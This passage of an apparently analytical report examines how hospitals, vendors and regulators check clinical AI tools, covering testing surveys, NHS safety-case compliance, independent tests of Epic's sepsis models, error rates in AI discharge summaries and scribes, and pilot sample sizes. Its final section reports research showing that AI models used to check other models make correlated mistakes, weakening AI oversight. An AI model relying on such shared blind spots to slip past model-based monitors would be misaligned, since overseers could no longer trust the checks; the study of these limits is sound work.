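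Either free riding or a difference in skill would produce this pattern. A hospital that trusts its vendor's tests has less reason to run its own, and a hospital with the staff to build a model also has the staff to test one. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists the explanations that Nong's team suggested, including cost, a lack of technical skill or financial incentive, underestimating the harm, and a belief that nobody requires the tests. The survey can't separate these explanations, which call for different remedies, such as technical help for a hospital that lacks statisticians or a reason to run its own tests for one that relies on its vendor.

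The same article gives an example of what a local check can add. Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco, examined a scheduling tool in their record system that predicted which patients would miss appointments, so that staff could double-book those slots. Its inputs included ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. If both patients turned up, each got less of the doctor's time, and this would disproportionately affect the groups the model predicted would miss appointments. The hospital group dropped double-booking and instead offered likely absentees flexible times, telehealth and help with transport. Even a perfectly accurate model could have had this effect, because the harm came from how the clinic used the prediction. Hospitals were less likely to evaluate administrative tools of this kind than clinical ones.

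Small hospitals also plan to spend less on AI governance. Black Book Research, a market research company, surveyed 182 hospital leaders in late 2025. Advisory Board (2025) reports that the median small hospital had set aside 2.3% of its 2026 IT quality or safety budget for AI governance, compared with 6.8% in large health systems. Eighty per cent of respondents found vendors' claims about AI hard to verify without formal governance. The survey is weak evidence, because the company sells to the industry and its respondents may not be typical, but the budgets are consistent with the federal figures.

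### Generative AI arrived before the evidence on testing

Everson and colleagues found that 31.5% of US hospitals used generative AI within the electronic health record in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 61% used it within the record in 2025, more than the 56.2% expected from those plans, and 77% used it either there or separately. The most common use was software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes.

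Thirty-four percent of hospitals used AI to generate discharge summaries for patients. Two-thirds of those hospitals got the tool only from their record vendor, so the arrangement in the discharge example is now common. Richwine and colleagues give no figures on how many hospitals tested these tools. The best national evidence on local checks is therefore about risk scores, even though the most widespread tools now write text.

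Everson and colleagues compared how hospitals evaluated their predictive models with how soon they adopted generative AI. They counted three practices: testing most models for accuracy, testing most for bias, and monitoring most after launch. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 47% did all three and 33% did none.

| Practices a hospital followed for most predictive models | Already used generative AI in 2024 |
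|---|---|
| None | 28% |
| One | 61% |
| Two | 55% |
| All three | 40% |

Hospitals that followed all three practices were slower to adopt generative AI than those that followed only one. Among hospitals that used generative AI or planned to within a year, Everson and colleagues put the gap at 12 percentage points after adjusting for other differences. They suggest that the most careful hospitals wanted more evidence first. That seems reasonable, but only about a tenth of the hospitals followed just one practice, and those that followed none of the three for most of their models were also slow. Adoption depended more clearly on a hospital's record vendor. Nearly half of the hospitals that used Epic, the market leader, had generative AI in 2024, compared with 16% of those that used Oracle. Many hospitals seem to have adopted these tools because their vendor offered them, whether or not the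 hospitals were ready to check them.

Critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, are a particular concern because they test their predictive models less than other hospitals do and have now largely caught up in using generative AI, which is harder to test. In 2025 they were still less likely than others to use predictive AI after adjustment for factors such as size and ownership, but Richwine and colleagues found no significant difference for generative AI.

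Summary tools also make different kinds of errors from risk scores. In AHA's *Avoiding Missteps*, an account of a conference session, the head of Intermountain Health describes a clinical summary tool that misread a nurse's note. Housekeeping staff had prepared a room for the next patient, but the summary stated that the care team had "cleaned the patient". A nurse would spot that error, but a test for accuracy or bias designed for risk scores would not cover it. Even the 71% of hospitals that evaluate most of their predictive models for accuracy may therefore have no suitable test for a summary.

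In a 2025 survey of health-system finance chiefs, 70% had some kind of AI governance process, up from 41% a year earlier, but only half thought they had the resources to put AI tools in place, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. *The VIBE-HI framework* cites another 2025 survey, of 650 hospital leaders, in which 22% were confident that they could produce a complete audit trail for their AI within 30 days, and 29% enforced a policy on keeping an inventory of it. In both that survey and Black Book's, 70% reported at least one failed AI pilot, so the two may overlap and shouldn't count as separate confirmation. If the 22% is roughly right, most hospitals would struggle to establish which version of a model drafted a particular summary a few weeks earlier, and the developer may have deleted its copy by then.

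### Safety cases in the NHS

In early 2025, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Public bodies in England have a legal duty to answer these requests, whereas surveys depend on what hospitals choose to report. The researchers asked how many digital health tools each organisation was using, and how many had the two safety cases that national standards require, one from the manufacturer and one from the organisation using the tool. Of the 204 organisations that replied, 178 gave a count. Together they had 14,747 tools in use, counting a product once for every organisation that used it.

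Only 17.3% of the tools had both safety cases. Another 8.7% had only the manufacturer's, 4.6% had only the deploying organisation's, and 70.1% had neither. Many organisations answered only some of the questions, so the number of tools behind each percentage varies from about 8,500 to 9,300, and the percentages add up to slightly more than 100. In the median organisation, about a quarter of tools had both documents. Sixteen organisations had both for none of their tools, while thirteen had both for every tool, including one trust with 50 tools, so full compliance is possible.

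These figures cover all kinds of health software, much of it old, and Oskrochi and colleagues did not count AI tools separately. Two of the researchers sell clinical safety services and so have an interest in finding a shortage, though the counts came from the NHS organisations themselves.

#### Do the two safety cases appear together?

The four percentages can be used to estimate how strongly having one side's document is associated with having the other's, though Oskrochi and colleagues did not do this calculation. About 26% of tools had a manufacturer's safety case (17.3 + 8.7) and about 22% had the deploying organisation's (17.3 + 4.6). If the two were unrelated, about 6% of tools would have both (0.26 × 0.22) and about 58% would have neither (0.74 × 0.78).

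| | Actual | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both safety cases | 17.3% | 6% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% | 20% |
| Deploying organisation's only | 4.6% | 16% |
| Neither | 70.1% | 58% |

The correlation is

(17.3 × 70.1 − 8.7 × 4.6) / √(26.0 × 74.7 × 21.9 × 78.8) ≈ 0.64

where the four numbers under the root are the totals with and without each document. This is the same measure as *r* in the formula for joint misses, applied to missing documents instead of missed faults. Where an organisation had the manufacturer's safety case, it had written its own for about two-thirds of the tools. Where it did not have the manufacturer's, it had written its own for only about 6%. The hospitals' reviews therefore did little to make up for missing work by manufacturers. They were mostly absent from the same tools.

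If missed faults were correlated as strongly, a second check would be close to useless. In the earlier example, the developer missed 20 faults and the hospital, working alone, would have missed 30%. With a correlation of 0.64, about 18 of the 20 would still reach patients.

A missing safety case in the NHS records doesn't mean that the tool is dangerous or that nobody considered the danger. Having one proves little either, because Oskrochi and colleagues describe safety cases that were lightly edited templates, or that one organisation had copied from another without adapting them to local conditions. Two such documents would count as full compliance but might identify no hazards that weren't already known.

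The correlation could also come entirely from differences between organisations. Suppose a quarter of the tools are in trusts that keep good records and have each document for 85% of their tools, and the rest are in trusts that have each document for 5%. Within each trust, having one document makes no difference to the chance of having the other. Overall, 18% of tools would have both documents and 68% would have neither, giving a correlation of 0.64. Real organisations vary more gradually (in the middle half of organisations, the share of tools with both documents ranged from 8% to 56%), but that variation could still explain much of the result. Data for each organisation would settle the question. Oskrochi and colleagues withheld theirs because it could embarrass the organisations involved, though many of the replies should be on public disclosure logs.

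The requests also showed whether the NHS organisation held the manufacturer's safety case, not whether the manufacturer had written one. One organisation said it didn't ask for the document when buying software because suppliers "should provide this by default", but it didn't record whether they had. Others read the rules narrowly. One organisation counted only its "five core" record systems as health IT, and some trusts reported three tools where others reported more than a thousand. A trust that doesn't consider a tool to be covered will have neither document for it and will probably leave it out of its count, so the true gap in documentation may be larger.

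#### Who has time to write them

A follow-up published in August 2026 suggests that a shortage of staff is part of the problem. BMJ Group reports that NHS trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time equivalent clinical safety officers, and the regional boards that plan and pay for care had 0.4. These figures probably overstate the time available, because most officers also had another job. In 11 organisations the work fell to a senior leader, such as the associate medical director or chief nurse, who may have the authority to stop a project but has little time to read a hazard log. Twenty-two organisations could not say how much time anyone spent on the work.

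The average trust in the original study had 107 tools and 1.3 officers. If each officer worked 220 days a year and did nothing but oversee these tools, each tool would get less than three days a year. That might be enough for a discharge tool that never changed, but if the vendor switched models every ten weeks, the first one or two updates would use up all of that time.

The researchers identified four causes of non-compliance, which reinforce one another: poor understanding of the standards, weak governance, ineffective assurance processes, and the treatment of safety work as an extra duty rather than a profession. Their evidence consists of short written comments on the information requests, without follow-up questions, so they can't tell how much each cause contributes. Officers typically qualify after only 9 to 12 hours of training, according to the original study, so hiring more of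 them would not be enough.

### Banks and employers

Banks have more experience of checking models than hospitals do, but there are fewer public figures on how well they check the ones they buy. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of the UK financial firms that responded said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. The regulators attributed the difference largely to models from outside suppliers, which accounted for about a third of uses. The firms rated themselves, and a bank that claims to understand a frontier model completely may be less reassuring than one that admits it does not. Still, the answers show that *information asymmetry* is normal in banking, even under regulators who hold the bank responsible for the result.

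Hiring offers a more direct test of putting every legal duty on the institution. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and laws on AI hiring tools. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers using these tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. The law placed no duties on vendors, which can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. Researchers who looked for the published audits found them at only 5% of the employers they checked. Some of the others may not have used a tool that the law covers, which outsiders can't easily check. An analysis of 116 audits that employers filed found missing demographic data and opaque methods.

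Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that bias often comes from how a system's parts combine. For example, a program that reads CVs might extract dates equally well for everyone but record a career break as missing data. A ranking program from a second vendor might then mark down applicants with missing data. Each vendor could test its own product and find nothing wrong, while the combination put mothers at a disadvantage. The employer is legally responsible but usually receives only a summary of how each product works.

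They also claim that even if all the companies cooperated fully, none would see enough to audit the whole system. That seems too pessimistic. An employer can compare how many men and women pass without access to the code, and a large enough difference would show that something was wrong. The employer would need the vendors' help to find out which part to fix. Similarly, a hospital can count the medicines a model omits without knowing why it omitted them.

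### Who thinks they are responsible

Interviews can show what surveys leave out, such as why a tool went unchecked and whom staff expected to check it. *The 'Wild West' of Medicine* (Ganesh, Schiff and Anderson, 2025) reports interviews with 22 people about AI in radiology, half in the US and half in the UK. Sixteen were radiologists or radiation oncologists, and most of the 22 had helped to govern AI in a hospital or a professional society. Radiology is a useful case because it has used AI for longer than most of medicine.

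Nearly everyone agreed that the clinician who uses the tool bears the final responsibility for the patient, but they disagreed about who should monitor whether the tool keeps working. Monitoring is a separate job because a radiologist checking one scan at a time can catch an obvious mistake, but a fall in accuracy from 94% to 90% shows up only when someone counts the errors over hundreds of scans. One US radiologist described a department that realised it had five AI tools and wasn't really tracking the quality of any of them. Staff had added them one by one, and none had seemed a big enough change to need a new procedure.

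Ganesh and colleagues warn that clinicians could end up in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures in a system they did not control. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted discharge summary is clearly at risk. The vendor and the developer can cite the signature to blame the doctor, and so can the hospital if it never decided who should count the errors.

The interviews also suggest that national funding doesn't guarantee consistent oversight. The UK government paid for stroke-detection AI across English NHS trusts, but practice varied about as much as in the US. One British radiologist worried that some hospitals were using the tools in a "slightly dodgy" way because they lacked the staff and equipment to use them well. Much of the governance depended on clinicians who volunteered for it. Some people saw AI as a medical device that needed strict controls, while others saw it as just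 more software.

Twenty-two interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. All but one of the American participants worked in academic medical centres, which tend to have more money and expertise than other hospitals, so conditions elsewhere are more likely to be worse than better. The tools were mostly narrow programs for reading images, and a regulator had reviewed many of these programs before sale. A text-drafting tool built on a frontier model may have had no such review, and staff may even more easily regard it as ordinary software.

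Research on companies that build and use AI finds a similar gap between responsibility on paper and work in practice. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, fairness testing usually came from worried employees acting on their own initiative or from companies responding to bad publicity. Since 2023, researchers have more often found specialist roles, regular testing and performance reviews that include documentation.

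The review's findings on regulated fields are less encouraging. A few studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely supported it systematically or assigned people with the skills to do it. An outside examiner who checked only for a policy would have rated these organisations well. Companies also had trouble keeping documentation up to date when models changed quickly, and it was often unclear who was responsible for updating it. A hospital that relies on a vendor's documentation may therefore be reading about an earlier version of the product.

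Most of the research in the review consists of people describing their own work. Two-thirds of the studies used interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. Most of the review's authors work at Microsoft Research, which is part of a large AI developer. 80% of the studies included American participants, while only nine studies included anyone from Asia. The trend towards formal roles appears in many separate studies, so it is probably real, at least in the US and Europe. Interviews are poorly suited to showing whether those roles lead companies to find more faults.

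### A hospital group that dropped its vendor

Some institutions do use their power. CommonSpirit Health, an American group of 150 hospitals, was renegotiating its contract for an AI tool that writes consultation notes when the vendor could not meet its requirements on the use of patient data, so it ended the relationship. According to the AHA account, the decision came from CommonSpirit's 25-member data and governance committee, which includes people from technology, clinical care, ethics and finance. The committee has also rejected 17 proposed uses of AI.

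CommonSpirit has 260 AI tools in use. If all of them went through the committee, it has refused about 6% of the tools it considered. This shows that the committee can refuse tools, but not whether it refused the right ones. The account also comes from the group's own chief information officer, speaking at an industry conference.

The committee dropped the vendor over a contract term, which its members could judge by reading the offer. They would have needed a lot of testing to discover that a tool left out one medicine in fifty. CommonSpirit was also an unusually valuable customer, but it still could not get the terms it wanted. An independent hospital that receives its discharge tool through its only record vendor could refuse the tool too, but it would have much less chance of persuading the vendor to change it and might have nobody to test the alternative.

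## How deployed tools perform against their developers' claims

The best evidence of how AI tools perform in hospitals comes from the few hospitals that have run a vendor's tool on their own patients and published the results. Surveys show how many hospitals test their tools, but not what the tests find. Most of the published studies concern Epic, the leading American vendor of electronic health records. Epic trained its older predictive models itself, so it is both their developer and their vendor, but its text-drafting tools run on another company's frontier model.

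### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about a third of the patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague. In 2018 Epic released a model that gives every inpatient a sepsis risk score and updates it several times an hour. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

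Epic's information sheet reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. The AUC does not depend on the score at which a hospital chooses to trigger an alert.

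In June 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model, using its scores from 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. With an alert threshold in Epic's recommended range, it flagged 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight to find one. Tech Brew (2021) reported that the model was "only correct 63% of the time", but that figure reflects the AUC, not the share of alerts that were correct.

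Epic disputed the findings, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It also pointed out that the model had flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. Those patients could have benefited, though they made up only 7% of the sepsis cases. The threshold argument is weaker, because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but raised the share of missed cases above 67% and left the AUC at 0.63.

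#### How both figures could be right

Epic and the Michigan team measured different things. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms.

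In a later study of 77,000 Michigan patients, the model's score depended heavily on when it made its predictions. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model scored 0.87, better than Epic had claimed, when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It scored 0.62 on predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 on those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs in the record that doctors already suspected sepsis. Its inputs included antibiotics, so its predictions were partly based on treatment.

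This helps explain why so many hospitals failed to notice the problem. A hospital that compared all the model's scores with its own final diagnoses could have got a figure like 0.87 and concluded that Epic had understated the model's performance. The hospital's test would have had the same flaw as the developer's, creating a *shared blind spot*. The Michigan team found the problem because it checked whether the alert came early enough to be useful.

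Outsiders also had little evidence for judging the model, because Epic publishes its models' test results on a site for customers. Hospitals had a financial reason to adopt it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* describes an investigation by the news site STAT, which found that Epic had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms. Epic replied that the programme required a sepsis model but not necessarily its own. It also cited a 22% fall in sepsis deaths at one health system after adoption, though other changes in care could have contributed. STAT gathered accounts from employees at several large health systems who said the model missed cases and raised false alarms.

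### Epic's other predictive models

The sepsis model was an unusually bad case, but there were others. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies that tested Epic's models outside the company. The table compares the AUCs for the five models with more than one study.

| What the model predicts | Epic's figure | Local studies combined | Lowest and highest local result |
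|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis (original version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| Death, to guide end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

Epic's claims were close to the local results for deterioration and readmission but well above them for the other three. Harder tests explain some of the shortfall. Two of the three end-of-life studies included only cancer patients, many of whom were very ill and so harder to tell apart. But the third covered 215,731 older adults, and the result was still only 0.82.

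In nine hospitals belonging to one network, the original sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This variation matters more to an individual hospital than the average does, and no single figure from the developer could have shown it.

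### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and hospitals could retrain it on their own records. Both changes addressed faults that outside researchers had identified, so local measurement probably helped improve the product for everyone.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86.

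| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the researchers' results supported the developer's figure. The new version also stayed useful, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians acted. The second row shows why each hospital still has to do its own testing. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, even though both hospitals had a good model.

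The last row shows a limit that the AUC does not reflect. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before that hour ended and had no blood count. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases. Many of the excluded patients presumably arrived visibly ill, in which case an early warning would have added little. The study was not designed to test whether the model saves lives.

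The choice of test still changes the result a lot. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham ran the new version for over five months without showing its scores to clinicians. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three standard definitions of sepsis. Under the definition that gave 0.89, the AUC was only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Two-thirds of the encounters were with people who went home from the emergency department, and the model could easily rank most of them as low risk.

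*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found a wider gap at three hospitals near Boston that had not retrained the model. The model's AUC was 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when each prediction was judged over the following eight hours, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The first method counts only the highest score before a patient's sepsis and ignores earlier false alarms, which ward staff would still have had to answer.

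### Tools that write text

The original sepsis model was a fairly simple statistical formula, so its accuracy doesn't predict how well a frontier model writes. The lesson about testing still applies, because a text-drafting tool can also do well on the developer's measure and badly on the one that matters on the ward.

The closest match to the discharge-summary example comes from a university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) tested an Epic tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o through Microsoft's cloud. Eight clinicians compared 292 AI summaries with the ones doctors had written for the same patients, without knowing which was which. Two clinicians rated each pair.

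The AI and doctors' summaries did not differ in total quality score, which gave equal weight to completeness, correctness and conciseness. The AI summaries were about as correct as the doctors' but less complete, and their greater conciseness offset the missing content in the total. Both reviewers would have trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries for routine use, but only 85.3% of the AI ones. Both rejected 3.1% of the AI summaries. The researchers had switched off editing to test the raw drafts, whereas doctors using the live version must review and edit each one.

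*Ambient scribes*, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes, have had more testing. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used one for two months in 2024 and produced 7,545 notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report the doctors' own checks of 356 drafts:

| Fault | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 18% |
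| Invented something nobody had discussed | 11.5% |
| Included or misattributed something by accident | 9.3% |
| Bias | 1.1% |
| Any error posing a serious risk if uncorrected | 5.3% |

The serious errors included an instruction to take aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had not given. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a serious error.

The vendor supplied a different measure, the share of words that doctors changed. The median was 9%, and doctors left 15% of the drafts untouched. These results don't contradict the local figures but would be a poor substitute for them, because the number of words changed doesn't show how serious an error was. Correcting a tenfold overdose might change only one word, far fewer than rewriting a clumsy paragraph. Technical problems also meant that the vendor could provide the measure for only 960 individual notes.

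A vendor and a hospital can both correctly report very different error rates for the same tool if the vendor counts errors per sentence and the hospital counts them per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation of 12,999 sentences in which 1.47% contained invented material. If such errors occur independently, about 26% of twenty-sentence notes would contain at least one.

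Some faults appear only in particular working conditions. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two vendors' scribes in simulated consultations where an interpreter made mistakes. One scribe carried 55% of the mistakes into its notes, and the other carried 60%. A developer that compared the notes with what the interpreter said in English might have scored many of those notes as accurate. A clinic with many patients who need interpreters has a much stronger reason to look for this fault than the developer.

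Tools that draft replies to patients' messages show a similar gap between rated quality and usefulness in practice. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that reviewers in many studies rated AI replies as good as clinicians' or better, but that clinicians in live pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always edited them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a live study of 10,679 replies, in which doctors with access to GPT-4 drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time answering them.

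Local testing does not seem to have stopped a deployment at either Groningen or Davis. Davis is moving towards wider use and studying whether the vendor's editing measure can replace doctors' ratings in long-term monitoring. Both hospitals tested models that are now old, so current tools probably make fewer of these errors, but each hospital would have to measure how many fewer.

### What changes after approval

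A tool's performance can drift even if nobody alters it. In *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Piatek reports that sepsis alerts jumped at 24 American hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Dutta and colleagues, however, found no drift when they checked the new sepsis model week by week.

The best measurement of a version change also comes from the sepsis model. After the four health systems switched to the new version, they kept the old one running in the background, so both scored the same patients. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new one did better at every site. A hospital could test a new drafting model the same way, by having the old and new versions summarise the same admissions, if the vendor let it run both.

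Few published studies seem to compare how text-drafting tools perform in use with what their developers claim. The Groningen and Davis studies each measured a tool over a single short period. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking how much doctors edit the drafts, but doctors may edit less either because the drafts have improved or because they have stopped reading them carefully. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026) reports that speakers at a July meeting of health-system executives described checks that were thorough before launch but limited afterwards. One speaker said that vendors update AI features on their own schedule and that no health system can monitor them all.

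#### Which causes each side controls

The hospital controls the alert threshold and how quickly staff take blood. It also decides whether to retrain the model and how long to mute alerts after a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm silenced a later, correct one. Hospitals also have some choice over which version of a model they use. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original sepsis model, four years after the Michigan study and nearly three after Epic released a better version.

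The developer controls the training data, and in Epic's case it also chose the definition of sepsis and the inputs. The low AUC of the original model was therefore mostly Epic's responsibility, but the number of alerts depended partly on the threshold each hospital chose.

Vendors have more control over text-drafting tools. The Groningen researchers could not choose the model, and Epic would not let them publish its prompt. The tool received laboratory results and vital signs only if someone had mentioned them in the notes. The hospital could ask its doctors to write fuller notes, but it would need Epic to change what the model received.

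### What a 300-case pilot can miss

Suppose the discharge tool makes one serious error in every 1,000 summaries, such as omitting a blood thinner. A hospital tests it on 300 cases, about the size of the Groningen study. The chance that the sample contains no serious error is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

The hospital's reviewers therefore have about a 74% chance of finding no serious errors. If they miss 30% of the errors they read, that chance rises to 81%. At 30,000 discharges a year, the tool would produce about 30 serious errors a year before the doctors who sign the drafts correct any.

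Finding no errors in 300 cases does rule out very bad tools. Under the statistical "rule of three", if a test finds no errors in *n* cases, the true error rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 300 cases that limit is 1%, which is still ten times the assumed rate. At the assumed rate, the hospital would have to check about 3,000 summaries to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error.

Small pilots are good at detecting common faults. The Davis doctors needed only 356 drafts to discover that about one in twenty contained a serious error. But many tests are smaller. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, a study at an NHS trust in London, kept nine cases for its final test. If a fault affects one summary in ten, a nine-case test has about a 39% chance of missing it.

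Hospitals would learn much more by pooling their results. If forty hospitals each checked 300 summaries, about 30 of them would find no serious errors, nine would find one, and one or two would find more. Most would approve the tool, and those that found one error might dismiss it as a fluke. Together they would have about 12 errors in 12,000 summaries, enough to estimate the rate roughly and look for a pattern. Errors that came mostly from two hospitals would probably have a local cause, such as the way staff write notes, while evenly spread errors would more likely come from the vendor's product or the developer's model.

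Version changes strengthen the case for pooling. If an update doubled the error rate to two per 1,000 summaries, reviewers would need to check about 23,500 summaries from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. A hospital with 30,000 discharges a year produces about 5,800 summaries in ten weeks. If the vendor changed models every ten weeks, the hospital would be unlikely to detect the change before the next update, even if it checked every summary. Forty hospitals pooling their results would need to check about 590 each from each version. They would all have to be using the same version and count errors in the same way, which shared testing schemes are meant to arrange.

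### Whose results get published

Most of the published tests come from large academic centres such as Michigan, Duke and Yale, so the results may not apply to smaller hospitals. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, expect smaller hospitals to rely more on vendors' assurances. The revised sepsis model did better at the sites that included community or safety-net hospitals than at the two specialist centres, so academic results could even understate how well tools work at some small hospitals.

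It is also unclear which results go unpublished. A famous tool's failure makes a more interesting paper than a routine success, and a hospital that finds and fixes a fault before launch may never write it up. Both would make tools look worse in published tests than they are in the average deployment. But Patel and colleagues warn of the opposite bias, in which researchers leave poor results unpublished. Hospitals that depend on a vendor may also prefer to complain privately.

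The Mass General Brigham study provides rare data on very small hospitals. Its two critical access hospitals recorded 11,215 encounters in five and a half months, including 102 that involved sepsis. The model's AUC there was 0.89, the same as for the whole group. The two hospitals benefited from a model that the group had trained on about 250,000 encounters. Epic recommends at least 35,000 encounters for retraining, which a single hospital of that size would need nearly three years to collect.

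## Experiments on whether a second check finds different errors

A hospital that tests a tool on its own patients learns how often the tool fails, but not whether its review misses the same faults as the developer's. Controlled experiments can show this overlap because researchers know the right answer to each case and can compare two checkers on it. In an early experiment in 1986, Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recounts that the versions failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated. This was probably because some inputs were hard for every programmer to handle.

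The newer experiments mostly compare AI models with each other or give doctors faulty AI advice. Neither setup has a developer's safety team and a local review board examine the same tool, so the results apply only indirectly to split oversight.

### How alike AI models' mistakes are

The correlation *r* in the formula for joint misses depends on how often two checkers fail on the same case. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, pairs matched 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

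The relevant measure depends on how the checker works. If a second model only passes or fails a draft discharge summary, any error it misses gets through. If it writes its own summary and a program compares the two, the program would flag mistakes that differ and miss only those the summaries share.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce, because accurate models often agree by chance. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, they score 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this score by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability each model gives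 to each option.

Both teams found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' study, models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models when they compared each one only with other developers' models.

The models in both studies are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested much newer ones as judges that had to pick the better of two responses. The table gives the results on 400 pairs of responses. The fourth column converts the correlation *r* into the number of unrelated judges that would provide as much information as *k* judges, using *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

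| Judges | Average accuracy | Average correlation of errors | Equivalent number of unrelated judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
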